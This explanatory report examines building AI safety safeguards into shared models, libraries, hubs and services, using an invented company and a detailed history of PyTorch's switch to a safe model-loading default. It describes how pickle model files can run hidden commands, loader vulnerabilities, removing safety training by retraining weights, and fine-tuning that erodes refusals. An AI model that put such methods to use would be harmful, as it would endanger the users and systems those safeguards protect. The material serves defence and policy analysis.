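# Building AI safety into shared infrastructure, base models and default tooling

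## The components AI developers share, and why safety work aims at them

Most organisations that build with AI download a model that another company trained, adapt it with free software and run it on rented machines. A shared component is any library, model, platform or tool that many separate developers build on. One approach to AI safety puts safeguards into these components, so that the safeguards reach developers who never looked for them. For example, a laboratory might train a model to refuse dangerous requests before releasing it, or a cloud provider might run a filter on every request until the customer turns it off. This approach depends on defaults, the settings a component uses when the developer chooses nothing, because busy people often leave them unchanged.

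### From download to product

Fernley is an invented company with four engineers and a product for letting agents. It wants an assistant that answers tenants' questions about repairs and can book a plumber.

An engineer at Fernley begins at Hugging Face, the largest site for publishing and downloading models. She picks a model with 8 billion parameters (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) from Qwen, a family published by the Chinese company Alibaba. Models of about this size are a common choice. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models and found that those with 7 to 9 billion parameters drew a third of all downloads. Her model is open-weight, so anyone can download its parameters, run them and alter them. It is also Fernley's base model, a released model that others adapt. Alibaba has already trained it to refuse some requests, so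 Fernley inherits its first safety decisions before it writes any code. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) describes choosing the model as a developer's first step and urges developers to consult safety benchmarks when they take it. Fernley's engineer instead looks at accuracy scores and whether the model fits on one graphics chip.

The engineer then fine-tunes the model on Fernley's 6,000 old conversations between tenants and agents. Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model on new data, which changes its parameters. She uses TRL, an open-source library that Hugging Face maintains. TRL is built on transformers, another Hugging Face library, which is built on PyTorch, the framework that does the underlying arithmetic. PyTorch began at Facebook, and a foundation within the Linux Foundation now oversees it. The engineer copies an example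 script, puts in her own file name and leaves the other settings unchanged. The result is a derivative, a model made by altering a released one.

Fernley rents a machine from a cloud platform to make the assistant available to tenants. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the biggest platforms. Fernley loads the model into vLLM, an open-source serving program that started at the University of California, Berkeley. To book a plumber, the assistant also needs an agent framework, which is software that passes the model's output to outside tools, hands the results back to the model and repeats until the task is finished. Microsoft and the start-up LangChain each maintain one.

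If Fernley had paid for a closed model over the internet, it would probably have got some filtering as part of the service. François and colleagues note that most closed models come with built-in safety mechanisms, so the shortage of standard safety tools is worst for people who use open models. Fernley would have to find a guard model (a separate classifier that checks a model's inputs or outputs against a policy), connect it and pay to run it, and nobody there thinks of doing so. Fernley's staff have not been especially careless, but the safety of what they ship depends almost entirely on settings that other organisations chose.

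### How concentrated the supply is

More than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use Hugging Face, which holds over 3 million models, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), the NVIDIA chief executive's post announcing the purchase. Downloads are concentrated in a small share of those models. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the site's own August figures, reports that 1.5% of the models account for 99.2% of downloads.

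Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that the 200 most downloaded models, 0.01% of the total, account for 49.6% of downloads, and others have repeated the figure. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), a study of the hub's download history that shares several authors with the March report, gives the same 49.6% for a different set, the 2,875 models that made the weekly top 200 over 265 weeks. The March figure appears to be a garbled version of this one. The supply is still very concentrated, since 2,875 models is well under 1% of the hub, but that is about 14 times as many models as the March report gave.

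Download counts are a poor guide to which models people build on, because automated systems repeatedly fetch the same old files. Longpre and colleagues mention that vLLM's test routine keeps downloading a small model that hardly anyone uses. Derivative counts are a better measure for safety purposes, because a derivative starts from its parent's parameters, including the effects of any safety training.

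Lambert and Brand counted derivatives using the tag in which publishers record a model's parent, excluding format conversions and models with five downloads or fewer. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while the share of Meta's Llama family fell from a peak of 44% in August 2024 to 11%. Hugging Face's August 2026 count of all existing derivatives, quoted by Constellation Research, put Qwen first with 151,448, 2.6 times Meta's total, and Google second with 82,506. Alibaba claims more than 300,000, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). Different counting rules may explain part of the gap. In March, Hugging Face counted 113,000 Qwen derivatives under one rule and over 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag.

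All these counts come from one website, so they miss private deployments and models that people get elsewhere, as TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* stresses. Evidence from outside that website is consistent with the counts. Among 2026 research papers that used a single model family, *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) attributes 49.9% of the open-weight choices to Qwen.

So a safeguard that Alibaba built into Qwen would reach more new derivatives than one from any other developer of open models. Qwen might not keep that lead for long. The same safeguard in Llama would have reached close to half of new derivatives in the summer of 2024, but only about a ninth eighteen months later.

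Some evidence counts against the idea that a few firms supply everyone. Across models of every type, including image generators, Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to developers outside the top twenty rose from about 20% to more than half. They also describe a growing layer of intermediaries who repackage base models, often by quantising them, which means storing the parameters less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. The AI Wire reports that the Qwen team published only 54 of the 28,531 conversions of Qwen models into GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, so a company like Fernley may well get its Qwen model from a third party it doesn't know.

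*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps these lines of descent across 1.86 million models. One example is IBM's language model Granite 3.1, which had 18 direct children, five of them fine-tunes and the rest quantised copies. Only two of the 18 had children of their own, yet Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants over five generations.

A derivative model often has less documentation and looser licence terms than its parent. A parent's documentation page is on average about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derivatives have pages whose wording marks them as automatically generated. Google's Gemma licence restricts certain uses and requires anyone who distributes a derivative to pass the agreement on. But when a derivative's licence differs from Gemma's, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such conditions. A warning or legal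 clause can therefore disappear from one model to the next. Safety training is passed on with the model's parameters, but it may not survive further training.

### Why a good method does not spread by itself

Suppose a laboratory discovers a way to make models safer and publishes it. Anyone can now learn the method, but it protects Fernley's tenants only if Fernley uses it, and using it means giving something up. In AI safety, the "alignment tax" is the time, money or performance a developer gives up by choosing the safer version of a system.

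Safety tools for open models duplicate one another and often do not work together. François and colleagues list the extra development time among the main obstacles developers report.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a method for finding the training examples that weaken a model's safety, many of which look harmless to a human reader. Processing a full training dataset of 939,343 examples took about an hour on eight Nvidia H100s, chips that anyone can rent. A small company could afford that, but it probably lacks someone who knows that harmless-looking data can do this damage and who could run the analysis. The researchers also released a cleaned dataset, SafeTulu, so a developer who starts from it benefits from the screening without needing the skill to do it.

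Lost performance is harder to avoid. *DataRx* (2026) reports on three models that researchers fine-tuned for specific tasks at two learning rates, the learning rate being how far each training step moves the parameters. They measured the change in safety as

ΔASR = ASR(fine-tuned) − ASR(original),

where ASR is the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer. A positive value means the model has become less safe. Raising the learning rate tenfold, from 0.00002 to 0.0002, generally improved accuracy on the task. It also substantially widened the safety gap in all three models, on most tasks. This is an awkward result for anyone who hopes developers will look after safety unprompted. Fernley's engineer measures accuracy because her customers notice it. She does not measure ΔASR, so each sensible-looking adjustment can take her further in the wrong direction.

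In economics, *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes public goods whose supply depends on one member's contribution rather than the sum of everyone's. Under a best-shot rule, the amount available to a community equals the largest single contribution, and under a weakest-link rule it equals the smallest. Discovering a method is close to best-shot, since one success anywhere is enough. Getting everyone to use it is more like weakest-link, at least for some harms.

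Changing a default helps a great deal with some harms and much less with others. If Fernley's assistant tells a tenant to relight a boiler that smells of gas, the people at risk are Fernley's tenants. Harms like that add up company by company, so a safeguard that works and reaches nine companies in ten removes something like nine-tenths of them. But someone who wants a model's help with a biological weapon needs only one capable model without the safeguard, so covering nine in ten may barely slow that person down. This is a weakest-link risk, meaning that the least careful actor determines how large it is, whatever the others do.

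Hirshleifer showed that communities under-provide best-shot goods more severely than ordinary public goods, but weakest-link goods less severely, because nobody can rely on a neighbour's effort when the smallest effort decides the outcome. This probably does not carry over to AI developers, because it requires people who want the good and know that the outcome depends on them. Fernley does not know that the outcome depends on it, and a fraudster fine-tuning a model to write scam messages does not want the good.

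### Where the proposal came from

If a method doesn't spread because of the work each developer must do to adopt it, one answer is to do most of that work once, inside something everybody already uses. An early version of this proposal appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site that often covers AI risk, in response to a post by Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell. The post summarised Max Langenkamp's master's research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for which he interviewed 23 people about open-source software for machine learning. Everyone he asked called these tools crucial to their work and used PyTorch or one of its two main rivals, TensorFlow and JAX. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell thought that AI governance researchers, who had written at length about chips and data, had neglected the software.

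Two of their findings bear on safeguards. The first is that large companies fund these free tools partly to gain indirect control over what others build, and that control can work through defaults, such as which makes of chip PyTorch supports. The second is that developers tend to choose the most usable tool. Interviewees had moved from TensorFlow to PyTorch because it was more intuitive to write in, even though TensorFlow's original design was more efficient. TensorFlow later adopted PyTorch's interface. A safeguard that makes a library more annoying to use could therefore send developers to a competitor, while one that takes no effort might spread as PyTorch did.

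A reader in the comments, not Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell, suggested integrating alignment methods into popular open-source libraries, saying this could widen their adoption and reduce the alignment tax. The commenter's example was TRL, the library Fernley used, which had made it easy to train a model on human ratings of its answers. The commenter conceded that the same technique can also make models more capable in dangerous ways. Some other safety methods had no open-source version that the commenter knew of, including a published technique for using one language model to find another's bad outputs. The commenter also anticipated the objection that safeguards on the models of the day would do nothing about existential risk. They granted that this was probably right but argued, without offering evidence, that methods developers adopt early are more likely to still be in use when models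 are more dangerous.

There are two objections to the whole approach. The first is that anyone who holds a model's parameters can retrain it to remove the safeguards, often cheaply. The second is that when thousands of products rely on the same safeguard, a single flaw in it can expose them all at once. More varied defences might contain such a common-cause failure.

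## Choosing where a safeguard should go

A safeguard for Fernley's assistant could go in any of five places: the training library, the base model, the model hub, a hosted service (where a provider runs the model and customers send it requests), or the deployment software around the finished product. Much of the useful evidence on how to choose comes from ordinary software security, where engineers have spent more than a decade moving protections out of individual products and into shared tools.

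### Christoph Kern's argument

Experts published sound principles for secure software in the 1970s, yet the same few mistakes still top the lists of dangerous flaws. In *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety*, Christoph Kern of Google argues that the number of flaws depends mostly on how many chances for error are left open by the "developer ecosystem", his term for the languages, libraries, frameworks and deployment tools that developers work with. Even experts who know the rules can't follow them correctly a thousand times in a row, so telling people to be more careful changes little.

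His main example is cross-site scripting. If a website displays comments from strangers and the programmer forgets to clean up a comment first, a stranger can hide code in it that runs in the browser of everyone who reads it. A large web application has hundreds of places where this can happen. Google tried training its developers and scanning their finished code, but neither worked well. Its security engineers then changed the functions that put text on a page so that they accept only a data type called SafeHtml. Only libraries written by the security engineers can produce SafeHtml, and those libraries do the cleaning. A programmer who forgets this step now gets an error message and has to fix the code before it will run.

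Google used to find tens of these flaws a year in each large application, such as Gmail. The count later fell to low single digits across all the applications that use the shared frameworks. *Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025) gives a newer average of less than one report a year across hundreds of applications combined. A small team maintains the libraries for many thousands of developers and can often add a protection to existing products without any work from the product teams. These are Google's counts of its own flaws, with no comparison group, but the drop is so large that better browsers or luck probably explain little of it.

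Other organizations may not be able to copy this. Google keeps its code in one repository, and central teams supply the compilers and libraries. Kern says in *What's in the SOSS?* (2024), a podcast from the Open Source Security Foundation, that developers there have no practical way to build without these tools. A team that wants to use a risky function directly must first get experts to review its code and add it to a central list of exceptions.

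Nobody has that power over Fernley. If a safety check in TRL annoys Fernley's engineer, she can quickly install last year's version. Outside a single company, people may also disagree about who is responsible for the safeguard. *Where We Stand (or Fall)*, a study of one kind of defence in web frameworks, found that for a considerable fraction of risks, framework developers and application developers had different expectations about who should handle them.

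Kern's method also depends on a compiler to check whether a piece of text has the type SafeHtml. No compiler can check whether a chatbot's advice about a boiler is dangerous, so shared safeguards for AI will let more problems through than Google's did, even where everyone uses them.

### How strongly defaults steer people

A safeguard depends much more on its default setting where no one has Google's power to compel its use. In *Impact of Frameworks on Security of JavaScript Applications*, Peguero (2021) looked outside Google, examining 170 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub for cross-site scripting flaws. She found them in 12% of projects using AngularJS, a framework that cleans up text by default, compared with 38% and 43% for two other tools whose users had to write or import their own protection.

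Building a protection into a framework may not be enough if developers have to switch it on. Peguero then studied another attack, cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious site makes a logged-in user's browser send a command the user never intended. A framework called Sails had a built-in defence that was off by default, while users of its rival Express had to add a plugin. In both groups 14% of projects were safe, so the built-in defence did no better than the optional extra. Only seven of the 107 Sails projects had a forgery defence running, and another eight were safe because they handled logins in a way that blocks the attack. Comparing the results for the two attacks isn't a clean test of defaults, because the frameworks differ too, but the Sails result is discouraging for anyone who plans to add a safety option to a library and leave it off.

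In an older and much smaller study, *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security*, Finifter and Wagner examined the work of nine professional teams that each had 30 hours to build the same web application. They found 91 flaws. In 37 cases, the team's framework included a function that would have prevented the flaw, but the developers had to call it every time and had missed a place. For 30 of the 91 flaws, the team had used the right protection correctly elsewhere in the same program, so they knew what to do.

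Finifter and Wagner counted only two flaws where a team had left an automatic protection unused. But their "automatic" category includes protections that a developer must switch on once, and their password results make those protections look weaker than the count suggests. Four teams had frameworks that offered secure password storage as an opt-in, and all four stored passwords insecurely. The one team whose framework secured passwords by default stored them properly. Nine programs are too few to settle much, but this result agrees with what Peguero found in Sails.

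Defaults have been studied far more outside software. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people to compare opt-out arrangements, where people get something unless they decline it, with opt-in ones. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations. In yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised its uptake by about 27 percentage points. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) cites a company where 86% of new employees joined the retirement plan when it was the default and 50% when it wasn't.

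The effect varies a lot, however. Of the 58 datasets, 46 showed a clear gain, ten showed no clear effect and two showed a loss. Defaults worked better when people took them as a recommendation or as the status quo. If that carries over to developers, library maintainers should switch a safeguard on by default and explain in the documentation why they recommend it.

Researchers also dispute whether nudges (changes to how a choice is presented that leave every option open) work at all. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed a large collection of nudge studies and found no evidence of an effect after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. That finding covers nudges as a whole, so defaults could still be an exception. Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for the same bias in their own data and found that,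 if anything, studies with large effects were missing, though they warn that one of their tests is unreliable when results vary this much. The 27 points are therefore an unreliable basis for predicting what Fernley will do. The software studies are smaller, but they are at least based on observing developers at work.

A library could also refuse to run until the developer picks a setting. *The Limits of Defaults* describes an experiment in which 82% of people agreed to donate their organs when donating was the default, 42% when it was not, and 79% when they had to choose. Requiring a choice might work less well for safeguards. Many people already have a view about organ donation, but Fernley's engineer has none about screening her training data and would probably pick whichever setting ran faster.

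### The five places compared

The table describes how safeguards in each place usually work. Individual products differ.

| Place | Who is covered? | What does it cost the user? | Who can switch it off? | Can it be updated after release? | Can anyone see that it is on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training library | Teams that fine-tune with a version containing the safeguard | Training time, perhaps some accuracy | The developer, in the settings or the code | Yes, for teams that upgrade | The developer can; outsiders usually can't |
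| Base model | Everyone who runs the model, and users of derivatives that keep its safety training | No setup; some refusals of harmless requests | Anyone with the parameters, by further training | Only through a new release; old copies stay the same | Anyone with access can test it, but there is no setting to read |
| Model hub | People who download from that hub | Little for downloaders; extra work for publishers | The hub; users can also go elsewhere | Yes, for future downloads | Yes, if the hub shows it on the model's page |
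| Hosted service | All its customers | Delay, fees, some wrongly blocked requests | The provider, and customers where it lets them | Yes, for everyone at once | The provider can; the public mostly has to trust it |
| Deployment software | Teams that run that software | Setup, computing power, delay | The developer | Yes, for teams that upgrade | The developer can; end users need special proof |

A safeguard in a base model has the widest reach, but the model's maker has the least control over it after release. Fernley's engineer doesn't have to switch on Qwen's refusals, though her fine-tuning might weaken them by accident. If Alibaba later finds a fault in the safety training, it can't fix the copy on Fernley's machine. It can publish a better model, but Fernley might not switch to it.

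A hosted service comes closest to Google's position, because the provider can improve a filter for every customer at once. The provider can also decide which safeguards customers may turn off, as the big cloud platforms do with their content filters. Libraries fall in between. PyTorch's safer default for torch.load, the function that opens saved models, protects only users who upgrade.

Training libraries are harder to judge because much depends on whose data the safeguard checks. *OneShield* (2025) describes a bot that screens contributions to InstructLab, an open-source project from IBM and Red Hat in which volunteers submit examples for fine-tuning a shared model. The bot flags possible breaches of the project's code of conduct, such as harassment, and holds the submission until a person reviews it. People who use the resulting model benefit without doing anything. But the bot doesn't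 screen Fernley's old conversations, because Fernley trains on them privately. To cover those, the check would have to run inside TRL on Fernley's own machine, where it would make training take longer and Fernley could delete it.

Model hubs could do more than they do now, judging by how software sites handle digital signatures, which let a user verify who published a file. Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, measured signing at four sites in 2023. Maven Central, which distributes Java software and requires signatures, had them on 97.1% of files. The other three sites did not require signatures, and their rates were 1.0% at Docker Hub, 0.2% at PyPI, the main site for Python packages, and 0.1% for changes to models on Hugging Face. High-profile attacks and new official standards had no measurable effect on how often people signed.

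A requirement is much stronger than a default. Maven requires signatures and its publishers complied, but about a quarter of the signatures were invalid, mostly because of problems with the publishers' cryptographic keys. Schorlemmer and colleagues found no invalid signatures at Docker Hub, where a dedicated tool handles the keys. So a hub that required a safety test before publication would probably get results from nearly every publisher, but it would need to supply the test for those results to be useful. It should also let outsiders check the results. About three-quarters of the few signatures on Hugging Face were invalid, and Schorlemmer and colleagues couldn't find out why because the site does not publish the keys.

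Deployment software has the opposite problem from Maven, since using a safeguard is usually up to the developer. François and colleagues list several open-source filters, including NeMo Guardrails, which keeps a model off undesirable topics, and Guardrails AI, which checks a model's output and connects to the LangChain framework. Fernley could add either one, just as Express users could have added a plugin, though most of those users did not.

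Users can abandon a safeguard that is on by default if it keeps interrupting them. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask the user to approve each action by default. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, reporting on an Anthropic study, says that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. In August 2026 Anthropic announced a new default for most of its plans, in which an automated check reviews each action and blocks the risky ones. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did in the company's tests. If that holds in ordinary use, the automated check is more effective as well as less disruptive. The change also makes a great many users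 dependent on the same check.

The last column of the table matters most to people who never see the settings. A tenant who chats with Fernley's assistant can't tell whether a filter is running. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) proposes a way for the developer to prove that it is. The developer runs the agent inside a protected area of a chip, together with an open-source program that passes every message through a known filter. The chip records a fingerprint of that program. For each reply, it signs a document containing the fingerprint and a short code computed from the user's message and the reply. The user's software compares the fingerprint with that of the published program. If they match, the filter ran on that reply, and the developer has not had to reveal how the agent works. This proves only that the filter ran, since a weak filter would produce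 an equally valid signature.

### How much harm a default prevents

The columns on coverage, switching off and updates fit into one small calculation. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose 1,000 teams build AI products and 800 of them use a certain library. Of those, 720 run a version in which a new safeguard is on by default, and 684 leave it on. That last step assumes that 95% of teams keep the default. tl;dr sec's *The Race to Make a Business of Secure Defaults* gives the same figure for how many people stay with the secure option in a well-designed system, but as an expectation among security engineers and not a measurement. Suppose also that the safeguard prevents 80% of accidents wherever it runs, and that all teams are equally accident-prone. The fall in accidents is then

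(684 ÷ 1,000) × 0.80 ≈ 0.55, or about 55%.

If the safeguard is instead an option that 150 teams switch on, the fall is

(150 ÷ 1,000) × 0.80 = 0.12, or 12%.

The same safeguard is more than four times as useful when it is on by default. Some teams still aren't covered, because 200 never use the library, 80 run an old version and 36 switch the safeguard off. In this example, a maintainer would gain more by persuading people to upgrade than by making the safeguard harder to disable. A hosted service with the same 800 customers would have no old versions in use, and accidents would fall by about 61%.

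Some teams have more accidents than others, and these differences could strengthen or weaken the case for making the safeguard a default. Teams that volunteer for a safeguard are probably more careful than most. If the 150 volunteers each have half as many accidents as an ordinary team, their use of the safeguard prevents about 6% of all accidents instead of 12%, so the default compares even better. But the 36 teams that switch it off may be taking unusual risks. If each has ten times as many accidents as an ordinary team, the default prevents about 41% of all accidents instead of 55%. A maintainer who knows only how many teams kept the safeguard can't tell these situations apart.

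Now suppose the harm is fraud, and all of it comes from three teams that don't want the safeguard. They switch it off or use a library that never had it, so the default prevents none of the harm. As with any weakest-link risk, covering the other 997 teams would not help.

A careless user, which here includes someone who is busy or has never heard of the problem, would accept a safeguard that took no effort. A determined user knows about the safeguard and will work to remove it. Kern's results apply only to careless users. He describes how a programmer could defeat Google's protection for database queries by rebuilding a dangerous piece of text one character at a time from approved characters. He reports that this isn't a significant problem at Google, because trusted developers are very unlikely to write anything so obviously wrong, and he says the protection is not meant to stop malicious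 programmers.

Switching a safeguard off doesn't prove bad intent. Some of the 36 teams may have done so because the filter blocked tenants who asked about a smell of gas, and those teams would use a more accurate filter. The three fraudulent teams would remove that one too. For stopping them, coverage matters much less than who can switch the safeguard off. A hosted service has an advantage here because its customers never hold the model's parameters, so the provider can lock the filter and close the accounts of people who try to get round it. But a fraudster who loses an account can still download an open-weight model, so the locked filter helps only to the extent that the hosted model is better at fraud than the open-weight one.

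## Changing a default in a widely used library

Until January 2025, opening a downloaded model file in PyTorch could run any program hidden in the file. PyTorch's maintainers then changed a default to block such programs. The change took just over two years, and maintainers of other libraries can copy most of the steps and avoid some of the mistakes.

### How a model file could run code

A trained model consists mostly of numbers, which can't do harm by themselves. But PyTorch saves models with pickle, a Python tool that can store almost any object, and a pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding what it stores. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains how Python carries out these instructions using a stack of temporary values. The GLOBAL instruction finds a function by name and puts it on the stack. REDUCE takes a function and its inputs off the stack, runs the function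 and puts the result back. When the instructions end, the object on top of the stack is the loaded model.

A normal file uses these instructions to rebuild the model's tensors, the grids of numbers that hold its parameters. An attacker can instead name os.system, a function that passes commands to the operating system, and supply any command as its input. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a file that deletes everything on the user's machine before it reaches the instructions for the model. If the command did something less obvious, such as copying passwords, the model would still load and the user might notice nothing.

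Security researchers have warned about this danger since 2011. Kellas and colleagues cite malicious files on Hugging Face that steal login details or give an attacker remote control of the machine.

Hugging Face scans pickle files and displays warnings, but scanning has not solved the problem. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested PickleScan, the scanner Hugging Face uses, which wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. People who see that many false alarms will probably start to ignore them. Two leading scanners also missed two malicious models that Kellas and colleagues built.

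### From an option to a default

PyTorch added a safe way to open files in version 1.13, in late 2022. Developers could pass `weights_only=True` to `torch.load` to get a restricted loader. PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`* lists what the loader accepted: numbers, text, lists, dictionaries, tensors and a few related types. It refused to import anything else. The option was off by default, but an organisation could force it on for all its programs with one system setting.

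Few developers used the optional defence. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) attributes the low uptake to worries about compatibility. Few developers used the optional defence in the web framework Sails either.

In July 2024, PyTorch 2.4 began to show a warning whenever a program ran torch.load without specifying whether to use the safe mode. The warning explained the danger and said that a future version would turn the safe mode on by default. The same release added a function that let developers approve particular items the safe mode would otherwise block, so that a file containing an unusual but harmless item could still load safely. The maintainers had overlooked some calls in PyTorch's own code, which triggered the warning, and they fixed those calls in version 2.4.1. Other projects started to respond. DeepSpeed's *Add explicit parameters for torch.load* quotes the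 warning and sets the option explicitly throughout DeepSpeed, a library for training large models.

The maintainers made the switch in November 2024, at first only in the nightly test builds. The PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki announced it in *BC-Breaking Change* and mentioned a recent incident at ByteDance in which an intern had attacked training runs, partly by planting code in saved models. Version 2.6 brought the new default to everyone on 29 January 2025. PyTorch (2025) called it "an important security improvement measure" and said it would break some existing programs.

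Files that contained only parameters still loaded as before. Files that stored a complete model object, which PyTorch had long advised against, now failed to load by design. Other files failed to load until the user approved the functions they needed. The new default did not apply inside Meta, where PyTorch began, because the source code of version 2.6.0 made an exception for builds from Meta's internal code base.

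### What broke, and how people repaired it

Kellas and colleagues estimated how much the change would break using 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories that offered their models only as pickle files. In 219 of them, or 15.4%, at least one model would not load in the safe mode. People downloaded those 219 repositories 79.6 million times in a single month, which is about 4% of monthly downloads from all repositories containing pickle files.

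The error message listed two fixes. Users could set weights_only to False, which PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* says "will likely succeed", or approve the specific function that had caused the failure. Both came with advice to proceed only if they trusted the file. The quicker, less safe fix was listed first, and many people in a hurry will use the first one that works.

Developers turned off the safe mode, or proposed to, in several projects. A proposed fix for fairseq, a Meta library for language and speech models, set `weights_only` to False, which vviitani-amd, who wrote the fix, said would keep the code working as before. In a copy of the speech library Coqui TTS, a change titled *Fix: Add weights_only=False for PyTorch 2.6+ compatibility* did the same in both places where a shared loading function opens a model. The maintainers of flair, a library for analysing text, turned the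 safe mode off because their own models needed functions outside the approved list.

Suppose Fernley wants its assistant to read answers aloud, and the engineer installs a speech library with a change like this. She has the latest PyTorch and has never touched the setting, but the safe mode is off whenever the library opens a model. One maintainer's decision to opt out now applies by default to everyone who builds on that library.

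A framework that sits between a library and its users can also delay a new default. Lightning AI's framework, which organises training code written in PyTorch, began to follow PyTorch's new default in version 2.6.0 in November 2025, ten months after PyTorch made the switch. Within days, a project at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts had set the option to False so that its saved models would still load.

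Some of these opt-outs are reasonable, since a weather centre that opens files it made itself faces little danger from them. The risk is greater for a library that fetches strangers' models from the internet. These are individual cases, so they don't show what share of projects turned the protection off.

Other projects have moved towards the safe mode. ONNX Runtime's *Use weights_only for torch.load checkpoints*, a change from April 2026, explicitly adopts it in two of the project's scripts. PyG, a library for models that work on networks of data, used to fall back to the unsafe mode automatically and now leaves the choice to developers. zhengruifeng (2025) wrote weights_only=False into Apache Spark, a popular data-processing system. Because this opt-out was visible in the code, a reviewer was able to ask whether it was necessary, quoting PyTorch's rule against opening untrusted files that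 way.

### Flaws in the safe mode

The restricted loader still carries out pickle instructions, so it protects users only if it rejects every dangerous one. In April 2025 the security researcher Ji'an Zhou showed that a malicious file could run code even with weights_only=True. OSV's *PyTorch* (2025), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, lists this one, CVE-2025-32434, as affecting every version before 2.6.0 and gives it a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

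Careful developers who had turned the option on in an older version had therefore still been exposed. Version 2.6, released eleven weeks before the advisory, included both the fix and the new default. Anyone who upgraded promptly got both changes without having to know about them.

Zhou also found the next flaw, CVE-2026-24747, which affected people on the new default too. According to OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), published that January, a specially made file could corrupt memory and potentially run code by applying an instruction meant for dictionaries to another kind of object. A later OSV entry adds that a file could also do this by declaring more or less data than it held. Version 2.10.0 fixed the flaw, which had a severity score of 8.8. MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity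 agency CISA that found no known attacks as of 30 January.

Fixes don't reach everyone. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists vulnerable copies of PyTorch in two released versions of the operating system, and Debian's security team rated the problem minor. One copy, version 1.13.1, predates the change in default.

PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026) now warns that memory corruption might still be possible in the safe mode, and that a malicious file can make a program crash or hang. The default was still worth changing because attacks now take far more skill. An attacker used to need only one line naming a system command, but must now find a new flaw in the loader to attack an up-to-date copy of PyTorch.

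### A file format with nothing to run

Hugging Face took a different approach in September 2022, when it released safetensors, a format that can't hold instructions. A safetensors file starts with a short header that lists each tensor's name, type and size, and the rest is raw numbers. The file has no way to name a function, so the loader doesn't have to check which functions are safe.

To help people switch, Hugging Face built a tool that converts a PyTorch model to safetensors and opens a pull request, a proposed change that the model's owner can accept or ignore. Anyone can request a conversion of any public model. Casey and colleagues examined 1,032 repositories that predated safetensors and were changed in 2024, and found 4,889 updates involving model files. Of these, 418 added a safetensors file, and 95.7% of those came from owners accepting the tool's pull requests.

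But most owners did not accept the tool's pull requests. It had opened them in 35,094 repositories across the whole site, and 83.5% of the requests were still open while 13.9% had been accepted. The acceptance rate did rise, from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024. Casey and colleagues suggest that owners may not trust the tool or the format. Many may have stopped maintaining old models.

Only 27 pull requests had a real discussion, and in those the owners mainly wanted to check that the converted model still worked. Some reported corrupted files or worse performance. One developer cared more about how fast safetensors files load than about security. The conversion tool was also a security risk for a time, because it had to open the old files with torch.load. In February 2024 the security company HiddenLayer described how an attacker could use a malicious file to hijack the conversion service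 at that step.

Of the repositories that added a safetensors file, 98.7% also kept the old pickle file. This helps people whose programs expect the old format, but the danger remains because those programs can still load the pickle file. The two copies can also end up different if the owner updates only one.

These figures describe the migration of old models and leave out models that used safetensors from the start. Pickle files seem to be much less common among newer models. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found them in 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. Qin and colleagues found them in only 9.3% of similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, one of which holds an OpenAI model with 7.2 million downloads a month. The later study excluded older repositories, so the two figures don't show that overall use fell from 45% to 9%. They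 are consistent with most new models using a safe format while the old files remain. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* reports that only 6.6% of models have adopted safetensors, but that figure isn't limited to popular models.

### Who looks after the format

In April 2026 safetensors joined the PyTorch Foundation, the part of the Linux Foundation that oversees PyTorch. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), the Linux Foundation now holds the project's trademark, code repository and governance. Written rules set out how an outsider can become a maintainer. The move changes nothing for people who use the format.

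The move makes safetensors less dependent on one company. NVIDIA, which is buying Hugging Face, will not own the format. Competitors may be more willing to build on a format that none of them controls. The maintainers are also working with the PyTorch team so that PyTorch may use it to save models.

Daily upkeep has changed less, and Hugging Face's two core maintainers still lead the work. The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026) promises security and a wider community but mentions no new money or staff. If Hugging Face reassigned those two people, others would have the right to take over, but nobody has committed to paying them.

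### Steps for a maintainer

A maintainer who wants to make some other safeguard the default could follow PyTorch's sequence, with a few improvements.

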